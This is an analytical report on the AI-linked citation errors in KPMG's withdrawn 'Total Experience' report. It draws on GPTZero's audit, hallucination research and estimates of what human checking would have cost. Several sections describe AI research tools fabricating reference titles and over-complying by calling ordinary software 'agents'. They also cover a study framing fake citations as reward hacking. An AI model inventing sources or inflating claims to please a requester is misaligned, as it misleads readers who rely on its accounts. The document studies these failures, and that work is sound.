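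In KPMG's report, an accurate citation wasn't a sign that the claim was right. Only 1 of the 5 citations that GPTZero accepted fully supports its claim, compared with 6 of the 16 it called hallucinations and 5 of the 12 it marked "Unsure". Five citations are too few to show that the accepted ones were worse than the others at supporting their claims.

UBS is the best example. KPMG gave the FinTech Magazine article's correct title, and the article is about the right bank and technology partner. To find the error, an editor would have had to read the article and check whether it mentioned AI agents.

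The reverse happened with the Australian energy platform Zelora. GPTZero called KPMG's citation a hallucination but found that the announcement behind it supports KPMG's claim. Someone who checked only the citations would have been much more worried about Zelora than about UBS.

The one citation that passed both of GPTZero's checks is for İşbank's assistant, Maxi. KPMG claimed only that Maxi had held millions of conversations by voice and text in the bank's mobile app since 2018, not that it was an AI agent.

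This is common among the supported claims. The table below sorts the 33 assessed passages by whether KPMG used the word "agent" or "agentic" in their text, excluding headings. The support verdicts are GPTZero's, and the sorting is new, based on KPMG's text.

| KPMG's text | Supported | Partly supported | Unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions agents | 5 | 6 | 13 | 24 |
| Does not mention agents | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

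KPMG's sources fully supported seven of the nine passages that didn't involve agents, but only five of the 24 that did. The only unsupported passage among the nine is about Sun Life, and GPTZero's verdict on it is doubtful.

The seven supported passages include REWE's checkout-free supermarkets, which use cameras and sensors to detect what customers pick up, and Walmart's data service for suppliers. Neither is an AI agent, though both may be good examples of technology in business.

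Only three of the five supported passages about agents, those on BNP Paribas, ING and Singapore Airlines, are examples of a company using agents to serve customers. Of the other two, one reports a survey in which 38 percent of the Australian respondents who prioritized AI said they were already implementing agentic AI, and the other describes a platform that AUSTRIACARD offers for building agents.

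There could be more among the 12 claims that GPTZero didn't assess. Its closest match for the citation on Grab, a Singaporean ride and delivery company, is a page titled "Grab deploys agentic AI to empower merchants and driver partners". For BBVA México, it found an article from the bank's group about building agentic assistants. Both companies may well have had agents, whether or not they did what KPMG described.

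### The two CEO figures

Early in the report, KPMG wrote that 55% of chief executives ranked AI "as their top investment priority". It credited this to "KPMG research", with no title or date. But in its 2025 *CEO Outlook*, published the same month, KPMG reported that 71% of chief executives considered AI "a top investment priority". The figure in the 2024 edition was 64%, so that edition doesn't explain the difference either.

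GPTZero treated 71% and 55% as figures for the same statistic, but allowed that there might be a plausible explanation. Perhaps 71% of chief executives put AI among their top priorities and 55% put it first. The 55% could also come from a different KPMG survey.

Nothing in the report shows which of these is right, but the discrepancy isn't good evidence that the number was made up. If KPMG meant the *CEO Outlook* figure, it made AI sound less popular with chief executives than its own survey had found.

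### Too many AI agents

Most of the serious errors overstated the use of AI agents. GPTZero marked 14 claims as unsupported, 11 of them because the source described no AI agents, or none that could have existed at the time. The other three claims were about Verbund, Otto and the Turkish online shop Hepsiburada, where GPTZero thought KPMG had put the footnote two paragraphs too late.

The organisations in these examples often had relevant technology. UBS had assistants that search documents, and Greater Manchester had software that reads X-rays. KPMG described the software as more independent than it was, or as doing a much wider range of work. GPTZero also objected that KPMG described Kraken, a platform from the British company Octopus Energy, as operating inside individual homes. GPTZero had made the same objection about Qurrent.

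KPMG mainly exaggerated what companies were already doing. Its figures for Doctolib, however, were too low, and it was sometimes careful about timing. It wrote that agents "will" handle vehicle health in Toyota's projects and that they "could" one day coordinate trips for the bus company Slovak Lines. It also called this kind of AI "nascent" in Slovakia.

The exaggeration also affects KPMG's broader conclusions. At the start of its section on countries, KPMG wrote that transport networks with agents that plan trips and anticipate disruptions were emerging in Japan, the UK and Türkiye. Its main example for Japan was JR East, citing the 2019 press release, and its main example for the UK was TfL. The Turkish case studies are about two banks and an online shop, not passenger transport.

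KPMG wrote that AI agents were coordinating care across hospitals, insurers and pharmacies in France, Austria and Singapore. The French page gives Doctolib as an example, which GPTZero found to be partly supported. The Austrian and Singaporean pages have no healthcare case studies.

KPMG presented the United States, Singapore and the Netherlands as the furthest ahead, with agents already at work across several sectors. This was its boldest claim, and the evidence for it was also thin. The two American case studies, on Nike and Walmart, don't mention agents. In Singapore, GPTZero found support for the claim about agents at Singapore Airlines and didn't assess the claims about Grab and the bank DBS. In the Netherlands, it found full support for the claim about ING, partial support for Philips and none for KPN.

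## Did AI cause the errors, and how could it have done so?

AI probably produced most of the references in *Total Experience* and probably helped write at least some of the case studies. The altered titles are the best evidence, because people and ordinary citation software rarely rewrite so many titles. But no one has confirmed which tool KPMG's staff used, what instructions they gave it or how much they used it.

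### How a model invents a reference from memory

An LLM writes a reference the way it writes any other text, one likely word after another. Suppose someone asks a chatbot without web access for a source on AI at a Japanese railway. The answer may start with the company's name, since many references start with a name. Words like "AI" and "mobility" are then likely, followed by a believable publisher and a recent year. Each part fits the parts before it, but the model never looks up a document, so it can easily write a reference to one that doesn't exist.

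*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by OpenAI researchers, gives a real example. The researchers asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it to 2002. DeepSeek gave a different title and placed the degree at Harvard in 2005, while Llama gave a third title and placed it at MIT in 2007. All three titles would suit a computer scientist with Kalai's interests, but every title and year is wrong.

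Kalai and colleagues trace such errors to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. They compare writing a valid statement with a simpler task, which is to look at a statement and judge whether it is valid. A model that judges badly will also write badly. They prove that, for any pretrained model:

error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |V|/|E| − δ

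The error rate is the share of the model's output that is false. The misjudgement rate is how often the model, used as a judge, wrongly sorts an even mix of valid statements and errors. The error rate is at least about twice the misjudgement rate when possible false statements far outnumber valid ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. Birthdays meet the first condition, since each has 364 wrong dates for every right one, and models usually meet the second after pretraining.

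This matters most for facts that follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from examples, but knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help it predict the next person's. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of all the birthdays.

KPMG mostly cited company announcements and trade articles, whose titles are much harder for a language model to reproduce correctly than those of famous scientific papers. A famous paper's title appears in thousands of reference lists, while a press release's headline appears on few pages and can't be worked out from other facts. *New sources of inaccuracy* mentions a test on scientific topics with a broad consensus, in which only 0.6% of ChatGPT's academic references were hallucinated.

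A model's memory alone probably can't explain KPMG's endnotes, though. GPTZero found a probable source for 33 of the 45, and some of those sources were only a few months old when KPMG published the report. The Verbund announcement about the start-up Qurrent, for example, dates from July 2025. A model's training data stops at a cutoff date, as *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* explains, so a model available that autumn is unlikely to have memorized the announcement. If KPMG used AI for this endnote, the tool probably had web search or someone at KPMG gave it the source.

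### Do training and tests reward guessing?

After pretraining, developers train a model further to be helpful and accurate, which removes many errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist partly because of how developers grade their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests they examined use this kind of grading.

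They suggest stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If the penalty is three points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, published in *Nature*, reports an experiment with four leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered 4,326 factual questions twice and kept its answer only if the two attempts agreed. All four gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. A developer who used this method would therefore make its model more reliable but lower its place in an ordinary accuracy ranking.

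Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) disagree in *Incentives or Ontology?*, arguing that hallucination comes from the transformer, the design behind LLMs, because it has to continue the text and can't detect when it lacks the facts. In their view, rewards can change how often a model guesses but can't remove the cause. They report that false answers stopped when they added an external program that checked each claim against a store of verified facts and blocked the ones that failed.

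In a ScienceAlert essay, Xing raises the more practical objection that users want confident answers, and that checking whether a model is certain enough to give one takes extra computing power. A company may therefore have little reason to reduce guessing, even if it knows how.

Ackermann and Emanuilov are right that an external check helps, but they underestimate what training can do. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), researchers rewarded a small model, Qwen3-8B, for admitting uncertainty as much as for being right. It then declined 55.2% of the questions in one trivia test, mostly ones it would have got wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, which is a big improvement, but it still got most of them wrong.

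Current models also differ a lot in how much they guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. The test's hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know, as a percentage of the questions it doesn't answer correctly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), the company that runs the test, reported a rate of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The company's October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* gave 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Its November article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* gave 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort, has the lowest rate in the company's current ranking.

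Such large differences would be surprising if hallucination depended only on the transformer design. But the test measures factual recall, not citation, and these models came out long after KPMG's report. A model that rarely guesses at trivia could still cite the wrong web page for a claim.

### How a tool with web search still gets it wrong

A research tool with web search turns the request into search queries, opens some of the results, makes notes, writes the text from the notes and adds references. It can make a mistake whenever it writes new words instead of copying existing ones, even if every page it opens is real.

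The errors in the Verbund case study could have started with an AI tool that searched for AI agents at Verbund and found the announcement about Qurrent. The tool's notes might have mentioned Verbund, Qurrent, AI and renewable energy but left out that Verbund was only an investor. From those notes, it could easily have written that Verbund used the technology. It might then have added weather forecasts and smart appliances because they are common in articles about AI and energy. If it had not saved the headline, it could have made up a title from the notes, such as the one KPMG printed, "Qurrent: AI-driven Renewable Energy Systems". This is a reconstruction, and nobody has published drafts that would confirm it.

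Some search tools avoid the problem with titles. The blog post *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (aarontay, 2025) cites a 2023 thesis which found that early academic tools such as Elicit and Scopus AI did not fabricate references. These tools search databases that record each article's title, authors and date. Press releases and company web pages often have no such record, so a general research tool has more chances to get their details wrong.

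*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested products that KPMG could have used in 2025. It checked the web addresses that ten models and agents gave in their answers to a set of research questions. An address counted as hallucinated if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy of it. Between 3% and 13% of the addresses failed both checks. The archive is incomplete, so some of those pages may have existed.

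Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in "deep research" mode had the highest rate of hallucinated addresses, 13.3%, and gave about 113 addresses per question. OpenAI's deep research product gave about 41, of which 3.5% were hallucinated. Rao and colleagues suspect that tools that work in many steps sometimes combine parts of several pages into an address that looks right. A tool could combine titles in the same way, though the researchers did not measure that.

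Working links don't solve the problem either. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, who work for KPMG's competitor PwC, gave 14 models web search and 130 research tasks. They checked whether each cited link worked, whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim. Four of the models had these results:

| Model | Links that worked | Relevant pages | Supported claims |
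|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The figures for supported claims may be somewhat too low. An LLM judged whether each claim was supported, and the researchers reviewed only 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand. They also treated a citation at the end of a passage as covering all the uncited sentences before it, including some it may not have been intended to support.

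More searching made the results worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool use from 2 steps to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant. The researchers think models mix up facts when they have to combine too many pages.

*OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of AI agents on biomedical questions, had a similar result. Almost all the citations were to real papers, but 15.9% of those papers did not support the claim and another 28.1% supported it only in part.

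KPMG's endnotes look more like the output of these tools than like references from memory. Most lead to a real page about the right company, but GPTZero found full support for only 12 of the 33 claims it assessed. That is 36%, slightly below the rate for the weakest of the four models in the table. The comparison is rough because a human reviewer judged KPMG's claims and GPTZero had picked the report for its suspicious citations.

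### How ordinary software becomes an AI agent

GPTZero suspects that someone asked an AI research tool for companies using agentic AI in different markets, and that the tool was "over-complying" when it answered. Such a request assumes that these companies exist, but in 2025 there may have been few good public examples in some of the countries KPMG covered. An accurate answer would sometimes have been that the tool had found a chatbot but no agents.

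Training can make that answer less likely. Developers train models to follow instructions, often using people's ratings, and *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* warns that this also makes models tend to agree with their users. A tool that finds no agents may therefore offer the closest match, perhaps a forecasting program, and call it an "agent," as the request did. This mistake is easy to make because companies describe both agents and simpler programs as "automating" or "optimizing" something.

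*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) measured something similar with references. Naboulsi put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to 12 versions of open models, changing only the instructions. Asking the nine versions with further training for at least two citations raised the estimated share of answers containing a fabricated or misused citation from 34% to 74%. To check whether longer answers caused the rise, he also asked for long answers without mentioning sources. The rate was then about 28 percentage points lower than when he asked for citations.

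For the three versions with only pretraining, the rate fell instead, from 9% to under 1%, though they rarely cited anything. Naboulsi thinks developers' rewards may explain the difference, but he acknowledges that ordinary instruction-following could too. These models were also much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Still, a KPMG employee who asked for an example and a reference for every country would have put an AI tool under the same kind of pressure.

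The exaggeration doesn't prove that AI was responsible, however. A human writer would have had the same incentive to exaggerate, because the report's title promised agentic AI. Also, nine of the 33 passages that GPTZero assessed, including those on Walmart and REWE, don't mention agents.

### What the endnotes reveal

GPTZero blames an AI referencing tool for the errors in the endnotes because they are typical of LLMs and appear throughout the list. It argues that a human would not consistently paraphrase titles, give topics as authors or repeat the same information in several parts of a reference.

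The argument about titles is the strongest. GPTZero marked 27 of them as wrong, and the changes often bring a title closer to KPMG's subject. In at least five citations (Enel X, JR East, UNIQLO, Sun Life Philippines and Walmart), KPMG's title mentions AI but the title GPTZero lists for the probable source does not. For example, KPMG cited the JR East press release as "AI in Mobility-as-a-Service Applications".

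Six of KPMG's 45 titles, on subjects from banking to fitness, also contain "ecosystem" or "ecosystems", a word consultants favour. GPTZero lists titles for five of the six possible sources, and none of those titles contains the word. It looks as if someone or something wrote KPMG's titles from the case studies instead of copying them from the web pages. An LLM asked to supply missing references could easily do this.

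The wrong authors are weaker evidence, because a person or an ordinary program could put a company's name first as consistently as an LLM. Repeating a name within a citation is even weaker evidence. GPTZero's example is the Zelora citation, which names Intellihub as both author and publisher, but anyone filling in a form with author and publisher fields would do the same for a company's own press release.

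Citations 32 to 40 have a different format, with quotation marks around the titles and usually no separate publisher. GPTZero thinks that a more accurate tool produced them or that a human edited them. Its verdicts on them are also very different:

| GPTZero's verdict | Citations 32–40 | The other 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Exist | 4 | 1 |
| Unsure | 1 | 11 |
| Hallucination | 0 | 16 |
| Unable to determine | 4 | 8 |

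These nine citations are for Slovakia, Switzerland and Türkiye, three for each. Since the format changes exactly where the countries change, a different person or team may have prepared those pages, or someone may have used the same tool in a separate session. Either way, KPMG probably didn't produce the whole list in one go.

Bad references can't be the only thing that went wrong, because the claims with better references were no better supported. GPTZero assessed five of these nine claims and found full support for only one, compared with 11 of the 28 it assessed elsewhere. Five is a small number, but it includes the claims about UBS and Swiss Federal Railways, and both organisations rejected what KPMG had written.

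### What the AI Detector can show

GPTZero also ran some of the case studies through its AI Detector. It reported that two Austrian case studies, including the one on Verbund, were likely AI-generated, as were three Japanese ones, including the one on JR East.

AI detectors can't establish who wrote a text. Editage's *AI detection in academic writing* explains that they measure how statistically predictable the word choice is and do not check citations. They can therefore flag a true sentence written in a very standard style and pass a false one written in an unusual style. Marketing reports use many standard phrases, so they could be harder to judge than more personal writing.

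GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, created the detector as a student at Princeton in January 2023, according to Authors Alliance's *Proving Humanity: The Failure of AI Detection Tools* (2026). The article is very critical of AI detectors, but some independent results are better than its subtitle suggests. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago tested three commercial detectors, including GPTZero's, and an open-source one on human-written and AI-generated passages of different kinds and lengths. The commercial detectors did better than the open-source one, and Pangram, a competitor of GPTZero, made almost no errors. Only Pangram could wrongly flag 0.5% of human texts or fewer without losing accuracy.

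GPTZero's results for KPMG are therefore some evidence of AI use, especially because it flagged five case studies. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of human texts at random, it would almost never flag five human texts out of five. But the flags may not be independent, because the case studies share a house style and one feature of it could have caused all five. GPTZero also chose which results to report, and used them to illustrate case studies it already suspected.

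Even a correct flag doesn't show what the AI did. KPMG has firms in many countries, so someone may have used AI to translate a draft from Austria or Japan into English, or to shorten a human writer's text. The prose could then look AI-written even though a person found the example and made the mistake. Tech Times UK reported in its article on the Accenture case that GPTZero acknowledges its detection tools do not definitively prove that someone used an LLM.

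### Could people or ordinary software have done it?

People made mistakes with references long before LLMs existed. In its advice on telling a broken citation from misconduct, Times Higher Education cites an analysis of repeated misprints, which estimated that many citations are copied from other reference lists, and a review of medical articles that found quotation errors were common. A careless employee could have credited Verbund with Qurrent's technology or misunderstood the word "agents" in the KPN story. The footnote that GPTZero thinks is two paragraphs late also looks like an ordinary editing mistake.

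Carelessness explains the titles less well. People who copy a headline usually get all of it, and people who type it may misspell a word. They would seldom reword it to give it a different emphasis, and almost never 27 times.

The most plausible human explanation is that somebody kept rough notes without the headlines and later turned them into endnotes. A few of KPMG's titles read like notes, such as "GaiaB™ Agentic AI Platform Press Release". But many others look like finished headlines, and finding the page again would have been quicker than writing a new title.

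Citation software is an even less likely cause. It copies details from a record or a web page, so it can copy the wrong title, but it shouldn't add the word "AI". The computer scientist Toby Murray's warning does apply to the smaller errors, and a wrong year or author in KPMG's list doesn't prove that anyone used AI. Google Scholar, for example, sometimes shows the wrong year because it merges an early version of a paper with the published one, as aarontay notes.

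Alternatively, people may have researched and written the case studies and used AI only for the endnotes. Casey Fiesler, a University of Colorado Boulder professor quoted by Tech Times UK, warned that fabricated citations can appear even when someone only asks an LLM to complete or fix the code for a document. A KPMG employee could have pasted a finished page into an LLM and asked for references in the company's style.

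This would explain the altered titles and why so many of them match KPMG's text better than they match the source. It would not explain the false claims, which a human writer would have had to make separately. It also fits poorly with the AI Detector's results, unless someone used AI to polish or translate the text. GPTZero's theory is simpler because an AI research tool could have caused all of these problems, but a mixture of human exaggeration and AI-made references remains plausible.

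### How much is certain?

Whether or not AI wrote the report, many of the titles in KPMG's citations are wrong, and several of the sources do not support the claims next to them.

AI very probably produced many of the references, because no other explanation accounts well for the rewritten titles. It is less certain that AI found or wrote the case studies. The evidence is fairly good for the five that the AI Detector flagged and weaker for the rest, where GPTZero relied mostly on the kinds of error it found. The Slovak, Swiss and Turkish pages may well have a different history from the others.

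The AI Incident Database lists the AI system and the extent of its involvement as unconfirmed. It is also unclear whether staff at KPMG International or at the national firms prepared each country's page, and whether anyone asked an AI tool for examples of agentic AI. Drafts, saved prompts or the document's version history could settle most of these questions.

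## How did KPMG respond, and what checks would have caught the errors?

KPMG withdrew *Total Experience* and announced a review of how the report came to be published, but it doesn't appear to have published any findings by early December 2026. One person could have checked all 45 citations in a day or two.

### The withdrawal and the review

After the Financial Times alerted UBS to the errors, the bank said it would ask KPMG to remove the false claims. KPMG took the report off some of its websites on Thursday 11 June 2026. A KPMG International spokesman told the newspaper that the firm had done so while it investigated the circumstances of the publication, according to the article on Swissinfo. The following Monday, the trade publication International Accounting Bulletin wrote that KPMG had removed the report from "its websites", without specifying that it was only some of them.

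City AM printed the fullest version of KPMG's statement. KPMG said it takes the accuracy of its publications seriously and was "reviewing the circumstances surrounding" the report's publication. It added that it expects staff to follow its guidelines on AI, "including human oversight to validate content and verify independent sources".

KPMG did not say whether anyone had used AI for the report, although its mention of the AI guidelines suggests that someone had. It also did not say who had checked the report or whether it would publish a corrected version. It did not list the claims that were wrong, so someone who had already downloaded a copy couldn't tell from the statement that the ING example was probably fine and the UBS one wasn't.

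It's also unclear whose work KPMG is reviewing, since "all our people" could mean the staff of KPMG International or of the national firms.

No correction or disciplinary action seems to be public. Neither GPTZero nor the AI Incident Database has recorded an outcome. Companies often keep such reviews internal, so KPMG may have finished this one without announcing it.

KPMG's American firm has since made two announcements that could look like a response. In August, KPMG (2026) said that one of its AI products, aIQ Capture, had gained an outside certification after more than 900 technical tests, including some for hallucinations. In September, the firm announced that on 1 October it would merge its AI, innovation and technology partnership teams into one group under Todd Lohr, who reports to the chief executive.

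There is no evidence that the withdrawn report led to either of these. Lohr said he had been "pushing for something like this for several years" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *KPMG reorgs AI division to create new incubator*). The certificate covers a single piece of software, not how KPMG checks its publications.

### Rules that people don't follow

Almost two years before publishing *Total Experience*, KPMG (2023) set out its Trusted AI framework, with ten "ethical pillars" such as fairness, security and privacy. KPMG calls for human oversight at every stage of an AI system's life under the accountability pillar, and for data to be assessed for accuracy and completeness under data integrity. A Trusted AI Council, with members from across the global organization, guides how KPMG applies the principles and trains staff to use AI responsibly.

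These principles for "AI solutions" are very general. They would cover an AI research tool, but they don't require employees to open every source before a report goes out. On another web page, KPMG asks for "appropriate levels of human oversight", which leaves the level to someone's judgement. The guidelines the spokesman mentioned may be more specific. Even his one-sentence version would have prevented most of the errors if staff had followed it.

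GPTZero suspects that nobody at KPMG double-checked the citations, claims or sources. Ghani, an accounting manager writing in the magazine of the accountancy body ACCA, finds it almost impossible that KPMG published the report without any review. He thinks a vague review is more likely.

Neither has inside information, and both could be right. Several people must have worked on a report with a professional layout and a foreword signed by five partners. But if any of them had opened the sources, they would probably have noticed that the one cited for JR East's AI agents was a 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI. A reviewer who read only for style and layout would have had no reason to question that citation.

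KPMG also had good reason to expect that some staff would skip the checks, because KPMG International and KPMG Australia had helped pay for a large survey on the subject. The University of Melbourne ran it independently, and Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) published the results in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, five months before *Total Experience* came out. The survey covered over 48,000 people in 47 countries from November 2024 to January 2025 (Desmarais, 2025), including more than 32,000 workers (Melbourne Business School, *Media and Events*).

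Among employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it (24% rarely and 42% at least sometimes). Over half (56%) said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. Some 57% said they had hidden their use of AI or presented its output as their own, which makes their work harder to review. The true figures may be higher, since people tend to under-report behaviour that makes them look bad.

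Policies didn't seem to help much. Gillespie and colleagues looked at behaviour that breaks company rules, such as uploading sensitive information to public AI tools. It was most common where employees said their organisation had banned generative AI (67%) or had a policy on it (56%), and least common where there was no policy (33%). These numbers probably make policies look worse than they are, since employees without an AI policy have fewer rules to break, and some employers may have written a policy in response to misuse.

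The results for training are mixed too. Employees with AI training were more likely to report complacent or inappropriate use than those without it (63% against 46%), and a difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often people used AI. But trained employees were also more likely to evaluate AI's output regularly (53% against 40%). Perhaps training makes people both more careful and more confident, or perhaps the people who take it are different to begin with.

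The survey covered employees in general, not KPMG's specifically, and it can't show what happened with this report. But Gillespie and colleagues found no differences between industries in complacent or inappropriate use of AI after accounting for frequency of use, so there's little reason to think consultants are an exception. Telling writers to check their sources is therefore not enough by itself. KPMG could instead refuse to publish a report until someone other than the writer has recorded, for every citation, a link and the sentence from the source that supports the claim.

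### Checking the Doctolib citation

A full check of a citation covers whether the source exists, whether the citation describes it correctly, and whether the source supports the sentence. Citation 10 has problems with the second and third. It concerns Doctolib, the French company whose software patients use to book medical appointments. The endnote reads "Doctolib. Enhancing Healthcare Navigation Through AI. Doctolib, 2025."

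**Does the source exist?** It probably does. GPTZero's best match is a page called "How Doctolib uses AI to empower healthcare practitioners". An outsider can only guess that KPMG meant this page, but an editor at KPMG could have asked the writer for the link.

**Are the details right?** GPTZero found that the title and year are both wrong. The real title is about practitioners, while KPMG's is about finding your way around the health system. KPMG's title may have come from its paragraph on Doctolib, which ends with the phrase "healthcare navigation". The checker would correct the title and year and add the web address.

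Checking whether the source supports the sentence takes longer, because the footnote comes at the end of a paragraph with about eight separate claims. In two of them, KPMG wrote that Doctolib "now supports over 80 million users" and connects over 300,000 healthcare professionals, but Doctolib claims 90 million and 500,000. GPTZero thinks KPMG's figures date from 2022.

KPMG wrote "now", so a reader would take "over 300,000" as roughly the current number, but that is 40% below Doctolib's own figure of 500,000. KPMG's wording is still literally correct, since 500,000 is "over 300,000" and 90 million is "over 80 million". Doctolib may also have been somewhat smaller when KPMG's report came out in October 2025, because GPTZero was writing in June 2026.

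A second source might not be enough to check the figures. For example, an undated page about Doctolib from the software company Workday lists about 80 million patients and over 340,000 healthcare personnel. A checker who found only that page might approve KPMG's first number and slightly change the second. Using Doctolib's own latest figures and including their date would be safer.

Most of the other claims are about what the software does. KPMG wrote that it recommends doctors, books appointments, sends reminders and helps coordinate care. A checker could look for each function on Doctolib's page, though booking and reminders don't require an AI agent.

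The claim about agents is that "AI agents enable continuity across touchpoints". GPTZero gave this citation "partial support" but explained only the problem with the figures, so it's unclear whether the source mentions agents. The sentence is also too vague to check. An editor should ask the writer what the agents do for a patient, and cut the sentence if the writer can't say.

### How long would it take?

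The estimate below is for one experienced checker with only the printed endnotes and the internet. It assumes that the 33 sources GPTZero could match are mostly short press releases and articles in a language the checker reads, and that the checker gives up on each of the 12 vague citations after ten minutes and sends it back to the writer.

| Task | Citations | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
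| Find the source and compare the details | 33 | 4 | 132 |
| Read the source and compare it with KPMG's text | 33 | 8 | 264 |
| Search for a source that is too vague to identify | 12 | 10 | 120 |
| Total | 45 | | 516 |

That is about eight and a half hours. Some sources would take longer, especially long documents or pages in Czech or Spanish. If every task took twice as long, the total would be about 17 hours, or a little over two working days. Correcting the errors would take more time, since many of the case studies would need a better source or a different company.

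This is still very little work compared with a survey of more than 80,000 people, and it would be even less if the writers had saved a link to each source as they worked.

### What software can do

Software can do much of the first two steps, since a program can search for a title and compare the author and year much faster than a person can. But GPTZero's tool flagged most of the 45 citations in *Total Experience*, so a person would still have had to look at nearly all of them. It would be simpler to require a web address in every endnote and let a program copy the title from the page. That would have prevented most of the 27 wrong titles.

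Even a simple program that searches each source for the word "agent", which takes a few seconds, could have helped with the third step. Of the 13 passages mentioning AI agents that GPTZero marked as unsupported, eight probably cite sources that never use the word, judging by GPTZero's reasons. These include the passages on Toyota, UNIQLO, Enel X and Transport for London. The search would have missed the error in the KPN passage, because that source uses "agents" to mean human employees.

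An LLM would be more likely to notice the difference. It could also quote the sentence that seems to support each claim, so a person could look it up on the page. The person is still necessary because LLMs misjudge whether a source supports a claim too, and a vague claim can seem to match almost any source.

Ghani argues that manual verification would have identified KPMG's hallucinated citations. He is probably right, as long as the verification includes reading the sources.

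Ghani's full list of what a reviewer should verify also includes approved AI tools, standard prompts, confidence levels for the output and labels that separate AI-generated material from human work. The labels would have been useful because they show a reviewer where to look hardest. The other three seem less likely to have caught these errors, because an approved tool with a standard prompt can still describe UBS's search assistants as agents. Ghani blames automation bias, people's tendency to assume that a computer's output is correct.

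### Asking the companies

KPMG could also have sent each passage to the organisation it described. UBS and the other three organisations that replied to the Financial Times could have given KPMG the same answers before publication.

The 45 citations cover about 44 organisations, because one is for a survey. At ten minutes per email, writing to all of them would take roughly seven hours, plus some days of waiting for replies. Checking with some companies may have taken less work, if KPMG's national firms already knew people at the companies on their pages.

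Emailing a company can settle questions that checking a source can't. It would have helped with the 12 vague citations and with passages that have no citation, such as the one on the Emirates robot. Doctolib could have given its user numbers for October 2025. A company that rejected KPMG's description might have offered a correct one, so KPMG could have kept the example.

Asking the companies is a useful addition to reading the sources, but a poor substitute for it. Some companies wouldn't reply, and a press officer may not know exactly what the software does. Companies also like to look advanced, so a few might confirm an exaggeration.

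### Who could require the checks?

A paying client has the most power. Its contract can require the consultants to disclose any use of AI, link to every source and correct errors at their own expense, and it can hold back part of the fee until they do. After a researcher found errors in a Deloitte report for the Australian government, Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of an AI system, as Fortune (2025) reported. It also refunded part of its fee. *Total Experience* had no client to demand this, but companies that hire KPMG could still ask, before signing, how it checks the reports it writes for them.

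Professional bodies have some power over their members. The international code of ethics for accountants, which bodies in many countries have adopted, forbids accountants to be knowingly associated with a report that contains materially false or misleading statements, or information provided recklessly. A marketing report could fall under that rule. But the consultants who wrote this one may not be accountants, and it would be hard to prove that any accountant who approved it knew about the errors.

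Audit regulators appear to have little direct authority over marketing reports. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board oversees audits of listed companies and of brokers and dealers. *Total Experience* gave no opinion on anyone's accounts, and KPMG International, which published it, doesn't carry out audits. Britain's Financial Reporting Council can investigate accountants over matters other than audits when there is a serious public interest, but a marketing report on customer service would be an unusual case. A regulator might take more interest if it found the same unchecked use of AI in a firm's audit work.

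Laws against misleading advertising may be a closer fit, because KPMG used the report to attract clients. But most of the false statements were about other companies' technology, not the services KPMG was selling. No regulator or professional body is publicly known to have taken action over the report.

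## How far did the false claims spread?

Parts of *Total Experience* reached trade publications, company blogs and at least two chatbots, but the trade press mostly repeated findings from KPMG's survey. Of four trade articles that drew on the report, only one repeated any of the case studies with citations, and none repeated the claims that UBS, Swiss Federal Railways, Transport for London and Greater Manchester's health service disputed.

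### What the trade press repeated

GPTZero named three trade publications that covered the report (CXM, CX Dive and Mi3) and mentioned "a major Czech newspaper". It wrote that their stories had "repeated and recycled" KPMG's claims, including the doubtful figure that 55% of chief executives rank AI as their top investment priority. It didn't say which outlet had repeated which claim. The Financial Times article on Swissinfo also mentions the coverage but credits GPTZero's research, so it isn't independent confirmation.

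CXM copied KPMG's case study on Octopus Energy word for word. KPMG wrote that AI agents in Octopus's Kraken platform manage billing, forecast energy use and optimize appliances in real time. GPTZero found only partial support for these claims.

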